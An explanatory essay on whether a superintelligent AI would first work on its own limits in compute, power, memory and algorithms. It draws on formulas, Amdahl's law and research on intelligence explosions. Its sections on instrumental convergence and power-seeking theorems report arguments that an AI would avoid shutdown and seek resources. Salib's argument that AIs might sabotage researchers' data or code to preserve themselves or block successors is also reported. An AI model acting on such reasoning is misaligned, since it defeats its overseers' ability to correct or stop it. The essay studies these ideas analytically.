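# Would a superintelligent AI first work on its own limits in energy, chips, memory and algorithms, and would that be recursive self-improvement?

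## What limits the growth of an AI system?

Superintelligence usually means an AI that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all intellectual work. One claim is that such a system would early on work on whatever limits its own growth, whether electricity, chips, memory or algorithms, and that each gain would help it make the next.

The claim has no obvious author and is better treated as a combination of older ideas. The closest published version is in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. It considers an actor, which could equally be a company or an AI, that wants AI to progress as fast as possible. That actor would start with software, where improvements produce results soonest, and turn to slower ones such as chip design as the quick gains ran out. Leopold Aschenbrenner had already argued, in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *II.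 From AGI to Superintelligence*, that superintelligent systems would first speed up machine-learning research and then bring the same pace to robotics and other sciences. The oldest of these ideas is an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965, which is easier to judge once the inputs to an AI system are clear.

Writers define superintelligence differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, compares it with large organisations of people. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, compares it with "the sum of all humans" (Fortune, 2025). According to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, there is no agreed technical threshold, which leaves room for disagreement about whether superintelligence already exists. Elon Musk announced on 22 November 2026 that it did, but he named no model and gave no specific evidence,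 according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions.

Musk was answering a post about the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved it. Reports of that work conflict. Outlook India reports that the hypothesis remains unsolved and that Claude improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Even a full proof would be one result in one field, while the definition above covers virtually all intellectual work. LeCun's example does not settle much either, since driving is hardly intellectual work in the ordinary sense. Superintelligence by that definition is still hypothetical.

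### What a frontier system runs on

A frontier AI system, one of the most capable of its day, consists of a very large collection of numbers and the computation that uses them. Algorithms are the procedures for setting those numbers and for using them to produce answers. Chips do the arithmetic. Memory stores the numbers and delivers them to the chips. The kind that matters most here is high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack next to the AI chip so that data reaches it fast enough. Electricity runs the chips and the cooling. The fifth input is data, from which the system learns.

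AI can make some of its own training data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a method in which a model writes and attempts many mathematical problems, software discards the answers that fail a check, and the rest become training material for a later model. Developers also build simulated environments, similar to video games, in which a model tries actions and collects rewards. The chess program AlphaZero mastered the game this way in four hours. Both methods need an easy and reliable way to score an attempt. This exists for mathematics, code and chess but not for much other work, where data could remain scarce however many chips a company owns.

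Developers use computation for training, inference and experiments. Training, which sets the model's parameters, happens in large, infrequent runs, as Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* points out. Inference means running a trained model. It goes on all day and grows with the number of users and with how long the model works on each answer. Experiments test research ideas, typically by training a smaller model with some change and seeing whether it does better.

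All three compete for the same machines. An AI that does AI research uses inference to come up with an idea and write the code, and then needs experimental compute to test the idea. A smarter AI does not automatically make the testing faster.

Bob McGrew, who led research at OpenAI, thinks that testing ideas limited progress more than coming up with them. According to InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian report of a podcast interview with him, OpenAI's models were held back in 2024 by the supply of chips, their location and the networks between them, not by the number of engineers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the need for large experiments as one of the strongest objections to rapid self-improvement through software, but concludes that there is a good chance it would not slow the process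 until late. McGrew's experience comes from one laboratory when people did the research, so it cannot show whether a far better researcher, who might choose experiments more shrewdly, would need the same ratio of testing to thinking.

### Effective compute

A simple formula shows how most of these inputs fit together:

**Physical computing rate = min(N × s, P × e) × u**

**Effective compute = physical computing rate × A**

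N is the number of chips, and s is the top speed of each in operations per second. P is the available power in watts, and e is the number of operations per joule of energy. A watt is a joule per second, so Ns and Pe are both in operations per second, and "min" takes the smaller. The factor u is the share of time that the running chips are busy. A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of capability, with today's algorithms set at 1. If a new training method needs half the computation for the same result, A is 2.

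An illustrative data centre has 100,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, so running them all takes 140 megawatts. If only 100 megawatts are available, about 71,000 chips can run and 29,000 sit idle. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second at full speed, all the chips together could perform 10^20, but the power supply supports only 7.1 × 10^19. If the running chips are busy 40% of the time, the physical computing rate is about 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second.

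Electricity is the bottleneck here. Its shortage currently limits the whole system, so adding more of the other inputs gains little. The following changes, each made alone, have very different effects.

| Change to the data centre | Chips running | Effective compute (operations per second) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71,000 | 2.9 × 10^19 | – |
| 50,000 more chips | 71,000 | 2.9 × 10^19 | 0% |
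| 10 more megawatts | 79,000 | 3.1 × 10^19 | 10% |
| Chips of the same speed that draw 1.0 kW | 100,000 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 40% |
| Chips busy 80% of the time | 71,000 | 5.7 × 10^19 | 100% |
| Algorithms twice as efficient | 71,000 | 5.7 × 10^19 | 100% |

Adding more chips of the same kind doesn't help until the site has more power. More efficient chips do help, because they do the same work on less energy, which raises e. Once the site has 140 megawatts, more power gains nothing because the operator is short of chips again. Raising u or A, the last two rows, helps whichever input is scarce, because both multiply the result. Since u cannot exceed 100%, raising it from 40% can increase the result by at most a factor of 2.5, but the formula sets no upper limit on A.

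Schmidt's view, reported by Fortune, that "AI's natural limit is electricity, not chips" implies that P × e is now the smaller product. McGrew recalled that in 2024 the shortage was on the chip side. Both can be right if they describe different years or sites. P in the formula is also local, so surplus power in another region cannot run the 29,000 dark chips. Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School told Live Science that energy as a whole is not in short supply, but reliable capacity "at the right place and the right time" is.

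Memory mainly affects u, because a chip can only work on numbers that have reached it. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the memory beside each chip delivers 4 × 10^12 bytes per second and that the program performs 100 operations on each byte. That supports 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is 40% of what the chip could do, so the chip is idle the other 60% of the time. Memory twice as fast would raise the share to 80%. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would be busy only 20% of the time and do no more work than before.

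Slow transfer from memory tends to slow inference more than training. Training handles many examples together, so it uses each number many times after fetching it. A model that writes a reply to a single user, one fragment at a time, has to fetch nearly all of its numbers again for every fragment. A shortage of memory can also limit N, because a manufacturer cannot finish an AI chip without it.

Effective compute has grown so quickly because the factors behind it multiply. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar improves by about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware has grown by about 2.5 times a year, and algorithmic efficiency rises by about 3 times a year. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10 and warn that each figure is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the algorithmic gains.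 Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 on a basic measure of text prediction by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. The paper adds that a fuller accounting would look at what models can do in practice and at how the gains vary with scale.

The tenfold figure has no separate term for electricity, so it fits a period when buyers had enough power to run the chips they bought. In the data centre above, an owner who spent two and a half times as much on chips of the same kind would get no more computing, because there would be no power for the extra chips.

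### From effective compute to capability

Genewein and colleagues leave open how effective compute translates into capability. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, exponential growth in one means exponential growth in the other, but if returns diminish steeply, the same growth in compute produces only linear gains in capability. Data also matters here, because a system needs something to learn from, but the formula does not include it.

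Cunningham and colleagues treat training data and training compute as two possible bottlenecks on capability. They name three more for the research that improves algorithms: human labour, experimental compute and inference compute. Whether a shortage of one input stops progress depends on how well the others can replace it. If AI can do every part of research except, say, judging which problems are worth pursuing, then research can go only as fast as people make those judgements, and each additional AI worker adds less. Cunningham and colleagues cite some researchers who argue that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, in which case data would not become the limit, and others who expect a shortage of good data to slow progress.

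### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted by Forethought). He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

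*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts "intelligence explosion" among the few terms coined in this field that later writers took up. Another is recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI helps to make more capable AI, which is then better at making the next. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing that term in the 2000s, as an extension of Good's argument. Some, including the AI company Anthropic, use it more strictly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet".

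The first half of Good's argument is hard to fault. If the machine is better at all intellectual work, and designing machines is intellectual work, then it is better at designing machines. His claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons it might not: each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the process may run into a bottleneck that better design does not remove.

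The formula illustrates the second possibility. A new algorithm raises A on existing chips, so a good design needs little more than the computation to test it and train a new model. A new chip design raises s or e only after a factory has made the chips and someone has installed them. Raising N or P takes construction, which requires sites, materials and machinery as well as plans. If an AI in the 100-megawatt data centre found a much better way to make more of the same chips, the extra chips would sit unused, like the 29,000 that already lack power.

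## Why would a superintelligent AI work on its own limits?

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which leaves open whether it would spend its time doing so. An AI might have a goal of its own, such as proving a theorem, and find that more computing power would help. Or its developers might have it design better machines because better AI is worth money to them.

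These explanations rest on different premises, so an objection to one may not affect the other. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a philosophy paper, describes a way to predict an AI's behaviour under each. If the designers succeed in giving the AI the goal they intended, knowing who they are and what they want helps predict what it will do. If nobody knows its goal, one can still ask which intermediate steps would help with almost any goal. An AI's "goal", or what it "wants", means only the outcomes its choices favour, and none of the arguments requires it to feel anything.

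### The argument from the AI's own goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation of that paper, he uses the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot can predict the effects of its actions, including changes to its own software or hardware. Most actions help it once, but a more efficient algorithm would help in every future game, so the robot has a strong reason to look for one. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, since more of these would help with almost any goal.

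Omohundro (2007) already listed efficiency and resource acquisition as separate drives in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*. In the formula for effective compute, efficiency means raising A, u or e, and resource acquisition means raising N or P.

Omohundro thought self-modification was risky for the AI, because a change that subtly altered its goals could make it act against its present ones for its entire future. He therefore expected it to study itself closely and state its goals explicitly before changing anything. He still expected it to modify itself, and to treat any barrier its makers had put up as another problem to solve.

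Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. He also argues that some intermediate goals would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them (the instrumental convergence thesis). His list of these goals includes greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, better algorithms could let a software agent run faster on its existing hardware, and more computing resources could let it run faster and for longer.

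Bostrom says these reasons depend on the AI's situation. An AI that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. If it has no easy way to gather resources, or its rivals have already taken them, it may not find the effort worthwhile. He thinks the reasons are strongest for an AI that has nearly unlimited goals and could become the first superintelligence, because it would gain an enormous advantage.

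### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed what they call the first formal theory of this tendency. Their model is an agent that moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The power of a state s is, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions R:

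**Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]**

V(s) is the most reward that an agent starting in s can collect. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent puts on reward one step later. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the fraction in front turns a total over time into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent permanently stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average value of that state's reward. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of the two rewards.

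Suppose an agent can go left to one final state or right to a choice of two. Of the six ways to assign any three different rewards to these states, four put the highest reward on the right. Turner and colleagues prove similar results for much larger environments, provided the larger set of outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one. Shutdown is often a single state with no way out, so under most reward functions an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid it.

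The proof does not extend to chips or electricity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources. They also assume a perfectly optimal policy and an agent that can observe its whole environment. Trained systems are rarely optimal in complex settings, and most real tasks don't let an agent observe everything, although Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over. The word "most" in their result also counts every shuffle of the rewards equally, but developers don't choose rewards that way.

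Even within the model, the option with more power is not always optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one route keeps three final states within reach, for a power of 3/4, and another keeps only two, for a power of 2/3. The route with more power is optimal with a probability of just 1/3, because it is a longer way to the two states that both routes can reach and is better only when the third state is the best. An upgrade can likewise delay an AI without giving it a better option.

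### Worth having, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to have to what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. His other example is an AI whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to improve itself first would only delay the milk. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also separates what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue.

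To test the thesis, Gallow supposes that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether the AI is then more likely than chance (1/n when there are n options) to choose certain acts. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to luck, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. He finds no such bias towards cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources.

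This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that an AI would work on its own limits whatever it wanted. The problem matters less if we know something about the AI's goal. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that the goal is drawn at random, but accepts as a fair concern that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want something arbitrary. Developers would more plausibly give a superintelligence long, difficult work in which computing power helps than a simple errand such as fetching milk. Whether an upgrade is worthwhile for such work depends on the resources it requires.

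Gallow argues that nobody can say upgrades would have only small downsides for a superintelligence without assuming something about its desires, because a downside is something an agent does not want. That seems right, but for an AI with a long task, the time an upgrade takes away from the task is a downside by the AI's own standards, and we can compare it with the time the upgrade saves.

### Upgrading as an investment

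Suppose that an AI has T years to work on a goal and makes one unit of progress a year at its present speed. An upgrade would take d years, during which it could do nothing else, and would then make it g times as fast. Without the upgrade it makes T units of progress, and with the upgrade it makes g(T − d). The upgrade pays if g(T − d) is greater than T, which rearranges to:

**T > dg/(g − 1)**

If the upgrade doubles its speed, g is 2 and the right-hand side is 2d. A one-year upgrade is worthwhile if the AI has more than two years, and a four-year upgrade is worthwhile if it has more than eight. The table gives the break-even point, in years, for other cases.

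| Speed after the upgrade | Upgrade takes 3 months | Upgrade takes 1 year | Upgrade takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 2.75 | 11 | 44 |
| 1.5 times | 0.75 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 times | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 times | 0.28 | 1.1 | 4.4 |

If an upgrade would increase the total progress an AI can make in the time available, the AI gains most by upgrading first. For example, an AI might have ten years, make one unit of progress a year, and be able to double its speed with a one-year upgrade. It would make 18 units of progress if it upgraded at once, 15 if it worked on its goal for three years beforehand, and 10 if it never upgraded. So an AI with a distant goal could work on its own limits first, even if it cared only about the goal.

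An upgrade has to speed up progress towards the goal, and adding to an input does not always do that. In the data centre that was short of electricity, 50,000 more chips gave a g of exactly 1, so adding them would never save time. The AI therefore has more reason to work on its current bottleneck, whichever input that is, than to collect resources in general. Faster computing also helps less when the goal involves a lot of waiting. If the AI spends half its time waiting for laboratory results, doubling its computing speed makes it only 1.33 times as fast overall, and a one-year upgrade saves time only if the goal would otherwise take more than four years.

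On the other hand, the formula undervalues slow projects that need little of the AI's attention, such as a power station that takes years to build. Suppose a four-year project doubles the AI's speed but occupies only a quarter of its capacity. The AI then makes up the lost work five years after starting the project, rather than eight.

The claim fails for an AI with a short deadline. The prospect of a shutdown, or of a rival finishing first, has the same effect as an explicit deadline because it reduces the time the AI can count on. Bostrom mentions a high discount rate, a strong preference for early results, as another reason not to invest. The claim also fails when upgrades are slow and small. If an AI spends four years on an upgrade that makes it 10% faster, it makes up the lost time only 44 years after starting the upgrade.

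Small goals are another exception. For a fixed task that the AI wants to finish soon, T becomes the time the task would take at the AI's present speed. If fetching the milk takes 30 minutes, an upgrade that doubles the AI's speed saves time only if the upgrade takes less than 15 minutes.

Bostrom argues that an AI might keep acquiring resources even if its goal were as limited as making 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check repeatedly that there really were 32. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the AI would have a reason to keep acquiring resources for more checks if it had nothing better to do and no reason to save them. The checking would soon end if the AI placed any value on saving resources, or if its goal included stopping when it was reasonably sure. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the related point that an AI might want power to some extent without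 wanting it strongly enough to go to extremes.

### Would the upgraded AI keep the same goals?

The calculation assumes that the upgraded AI will still pursue the original AI's goals. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI would often have good reason to doubt this. Many people worry that humans cannot make a more capable AI share their goals, a task known as alignment, and Salib thinks an AI faces the same difficulty with its successor. A more capable successor with different goals would compete with the original AI for resources and might destroy it.

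Training a successor on the original AI's objective does not solve the problem, because a system may learn to want something that merely accompanied reward during training. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped it open more chests. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. In the same way, he suggests, an AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal, while a successor trained on the same objective might come to value casting it, making the successor a failure by the first AI's standards.

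A superintelligent AI that rewrote itself instead of building a successor could still end up with different goals, since further training could change them. Exact copies would have the same goals, but if the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy would try to bend the metal itself, so the copies would compete.

Suppose the upgrade has a probability q of changing the AI's goals, and that the AI makes no progress if they change. The upgrade is then worthwhile only if (1 − q)g(T − d) is greater than T. With a 10% risk, an upgrade that doubles the AI's speed is worthwhile only if the AI has more than 2.25d years, compared with 2d years if there is no risk. With a 50% risk, that upgrade is never worthwhile, however long the AI has. A 10% gain in speed isn't worth even a 10% risk. These figures understate the case against upgrading, because a successor that actively worked against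 the original AI would be worse than no progress.

Salib's objection is much weaker against better hardware. He calls it "a relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement", since the AI would run faster without any new training, although he adds that a large change in speed might produce new goals. More electricity, better chips and faster memory fit this description. So do some better algorithms, such as a program that does the same arithmetic with less waiting, because they leave what the AI has learned unchanged. A better training method, however, only helps if someone trains a new model with it. An AI that accepted Salib's objection might work on most of its limits without training a successor.

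Salib's argument is better at explaining why an AI might not make itself superintelligent than why a superintelligence would stop improving itself. He expects AI to become able first to see the risk, then to improve AI, and only later to align the result, so AI of roughly human ability would hold off on improving itself until it had solved alignment. A superintelligence is by definition past that stage. Salib himself says that if people built superhuman AI directly, it would probably solve alignment before they did and then improve itself.

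Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI would need to protect its goals. Gallow finds a bias towards keeping present desires, which supports Salib. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing means to one's ends, does not require an agent to protect its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to pursue a goal it has. If they are right, an AI could risk its goals without being irrational. That would remove a reason to refuse the upgrade, but the AI would still need a reason to want it.

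### Assigned work

The AI's own motives matter very little if developers assign it this work. A company that wants cheaper inference can ask the AI for a faster program, and the AI needs no long-term goal to write one. The company can then spend what it saves on training and experiments. Companies already assign some of this work to AI.

Gallow's random desires don't apply here, because the developers have chosen the task. Salib also sets aside AI tools that people use to improve AI and that have no conception of their own goals. He regards them as a serious danger, but they have no goals to protect from a successor.

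The investment calculation still applies, with the company's interests in place of the AI's. T might be the time until a rival catches up, and a company that expects only a short lead would favour quick improvements over slow ones. Competition can also push a company to continue when it would prefer to stop. Salib notes that leading American firms justify their pace by saying that competitors in China would carry on without them.

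A developer could assign an AI this work and still not get it, but only if the AI had conflicting goals of its own and could hide what it was doing. Salib suggests that AIs that feared more capable systems might corrupt researchers' data or add bugs to their code. They would have a further motive if they valued their own survival, since developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

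For an AI acting without permission, the physical limits are harder to work on than the algorithms. Salib points out that such an AI might need to build a semiconductor factory to improve its hardware, which would give people a better chance of noticing and stopping it. This obstacle doesn't arise when a developer wants the factory, because the developer can pay for it openly.

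## Which limit would it work on first?

An AI that wants to grow quickly should start with the limit where a month of work raises effective compute the most. Because gains multiply, we can compare upgrades that take different amounts of time by their average monthly growth. Suppose a better algorithm would double effective compute after three months of work, a better chip would triple it after a year, and a power station with enough chips to use its output would raise it tenfold after four years. That is growth of about 26% a month for the algorithm, 10% for the chip and 5% for the power station. On these figures, the AI should start with the algorithm and leave the power station until last, even though the power station offers the biggest gain.

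The order depends on the figures. Once the AI has found the easy algorithms, the next one might give only a 20% gain for three months of work, or about 6% a month, and the chip would then be the better project. A shortage of some other input can also change the order.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes one such change that the AI industry has already been through. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could easily switch to making chips for AI. The world's supply of AI computing has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, but the spare capacity is gone and there is now a shortage.

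### Amdahl's law

The bottleneck can also move within a single research project. Suppose one cycle of AI research takes 100 hours, with 60 spent writing code and 40 waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, coding takes 6 hours and the cycle takes 46, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. If coding took no time, the cycle would still take 40 hours, and research would be only 2.5 times as fast.

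Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the general rule:

**Overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)**

Here f is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. The overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), however large k gets. In the example f is 0.6, so the limit is 2.5.

Once coding is fast enough, the AI would gain more by working on the wait instead. At the start, halving the wait would shorten the cycle from 100 hours to 80, making research 25% faster. After coding becomes ten times faster, halving the wait would shorten the cycle from 46 hours to 26, making research 77% faster. Doubling the speed of coding again would save only three hours, making research 7% faster.

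The AI could shorten the wait for experiments with more chips, but it could also design smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early or make the test programs run faster. The last three are software improvements, so the AI's next project may be software even when experiments are the bottleneck.

### Substitutes and complements

Amdahl's law treats coding and waiting as separate steps, but a good researcher can sometimes trade one for the other. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if neither is much use without the other. For a baker, two brands of flour are substitutes, while flour and ovens are complements. Thinking can substitute for experimental compute when a researcher predicts a result well enough to skip the test, but the two are complements when nobody can tell what will work without trying it.

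Forethought uses a standard economic formula to work out what this means for software research. If L is the amount of thinking and K the amount of compute, both set at 1 today and given equal weight, then:

**Speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

The number ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = −1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with half the time spent on each step. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, unlimited thinking can raise the speed only to 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. That ceiling rises from 2 times at ρ = −1 to about 6 times at −0.4, 32 times at −0.2 and about 100 times at −0.15, and it disappears at ρ = 0.

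The research institute Epoch AI has argued that such a ceiling could soon stop improvement through software alone. It used an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. At that value, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as today. Economists' estimates of ρ for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15.

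Forethought's Tom Davidson thinks these estimates exaggerate the problem. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while AI could increase the amount of thinking by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. The number of experiments can also grow, because an algorithm that needs half the computation lets a laboratory run twice as many at the same level of capability.

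A sceptic can reply that the tests that matter are nearly as big as the largest training runs, and that better algorithms would not make more of these tests possible. Davidson answers that the number of possible tests has already fallen in the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing. If such tests were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed. He puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, which means a shortage of compute would make little difference until the amount of thinking had grown by about five orders of magnitude.

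Davidson is right that factories are a poor guide to AI research, but his range comes from conversations with researchers and his own judgement rather than measurement. An AI might reasonably start with algorithms on either view, but it would need more chips much sooner if Epoch's figure is right.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought divides the ways AI could improve AI into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, which yields better AI on the same chips. In the chip technology loop, AI improves how chips are designed or made. In the chip production loop, AI helps to build more chip factories and the power supply to run the chips they make. Faster memory belongs in the chip technology loop, and a larger supply of memory in the chip production loop.

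The loops differ greatly in generation time, the time it takes to complete one loop. The last row of the table gives estimates, in orders of magnitude, of how far effective compute could rise before reaching physical limits.

| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation time | About 3 months to train a leading model, much less for later adjustments | Weeks to start making a new design, about a year to make as many chips as already exist | Years to build a factory |
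| Needs from the physical world | Existing chips and power | Hardware experiments and time in chip factories | Mines, transport, machinery, construction and power plants |
| Room left | About 13 (a later estimate gives 6–16) | About 2 with present technology, 6 near the physical limit | About 5 using energy on Earth, 14 using all the Sun's output |

Forethought expects companies to automate software research first, partly because each generation of improvements takes little time. The work is done entirely on computers, and AI companies can produce the training data themselves by observing their own researchers. Chipmaking is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and experiments need physical hardware. Chip production also needs robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

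Several of these reasons apply only to an AI that is still learning to do research. A superintelligent AI could by definition already design chips. It would still have to wait for a factory to make them, so the case for starting with software depends mainly on generation time.

Judged only by the return on research effort, chips might come first. The researcher Carl Shulman estimated that computing power had historically doubled four or five times for each doubling of research labour, according to *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh podcast June 2023* (2023). For software, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, starts from an Epoch estimate for computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled only 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of chips, because chip researchers also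 had growing amounts of equipment to work with. Even if a chip project returns more per hour of thought, the AI could still work on software first because chip results take longer to arrive.

### How much room is left?

The estimates in the table's last row come mainly from *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), who call it a rough research note. They set aside regulation and other human constraints, and accept that progress could slow long before it reached a physical limit.

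For software, they compare AI with the human brain. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in thirty years of learning. In February 2025 they projected that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations. If an operation is equally useful in both, the brain learns with 100,000 times less computation, a gap of five orders of magnitude. They add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for ways a machine could learn better than a brain, which brings the total to between 9 and 17, with a midpoint of 13.

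Davidson and Houlden's later estimate starts at the point when AI can do all of AI research. They put the gap between that AI and human learning at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, and then list ways to do better than the brain:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more experience for the size of the brain | 10–100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3–10 times |
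| Better material to learn from | 3–300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 times |
| Combining the advantages of the most able people | 3–10 times |
| A better basic learning method | 3–30 times |
| Faster communication than language allows | 3–10 times |

These gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduce the top figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. They then add the gap between AI and human learning, which gives their range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

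The largest item in the list comes from Chinchilla scaling, a rule DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It implies that a language model should learn from about 20 pieces of text for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but, at one piece of information a second, takes in only about 10^9 pieces in thirty years. By this rule, the brain is far too large for its experience, and a smaller learner with more experience could match it using about 30,000 times less computation.

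James Tillman, also a researcher at Forethought, doubts the estimate that rests on this rule. It implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years, according to the notes to Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). The rule came from experiments on language models, so applying it to a brain is a very large extrapolation. Davidson and Houlden themselves say the best balance between size and experience might be completely different for a brain.

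Leaving that item out would reduce the estimated room for improvement over the brain from 4–14 to about 3–9 orders of magnitude, before any allowance for overlap. That is still a lot of room, but the other items are guesses too. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson said he had asked various people how large the gains might be and had others review the results. He called the limits "especially speculative" and agreed that the range should be much wider. Past gains offer little support for the higher figures. Epoch found that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 rose by two orders of magnitude in three years, and it found no examples of much larger gains over any period.

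The estimate for chip technology has a firmer basis because it starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit. One joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits, which Davidson and colleagues round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today, so efficiency could improve by roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude.

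This is room to raise e in the formula for effective compute. Epoch estimates that present chip technology could improve only about 200-fold, so most of that room depends on technology that does not yet exist. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go beyond Landauer's limit.

Energy is the limit on chip production. Davidson and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. They suggest that this share could rise a hundredfold, to between 10% and 30%, and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy the economy captures about 3,000 times. Together these would give AI 300,000 times as much energy, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude. Of these increases, the hundredfold rise in AI's share is the most relevant to the near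 future.

None of these ceilings is close enough to decide which limit the AI should work on first. Even six orders of magnitude of software improvement would equal six years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year. The ceilings matter more later, because the AI would have to turn to chips and power sooner if software has less room to improve than Davidson and Houlden think.

### Would algorithms really come first?

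An AI confined to a data centre would have to start with software, because that is all it could change. It could find better algorithms, keep the chips busier and divide computation differently between training, inference and experiments. People would have to supply any extra chips or electricity.

A company can work on all of these limits at once, so "first" may mean only "first to produce results". Its AI can rewrite programs while engineers design chips and builders put up a power station. It may even be best to start the slow projects earliest. If a power station takes four years to build and the company spends a year on algorithms before starting it, the station will be ready in five years instead of four.

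Waiting makes sense only if better AI would shorten construction by more than the length of the wait. If spending a year on algorithms first halved the construction time, the power station would be ready after three years instead of four. Forethought expects AI to shorten the slower loops in this way, but a company that isn't confident of such a large reduction should start building now.

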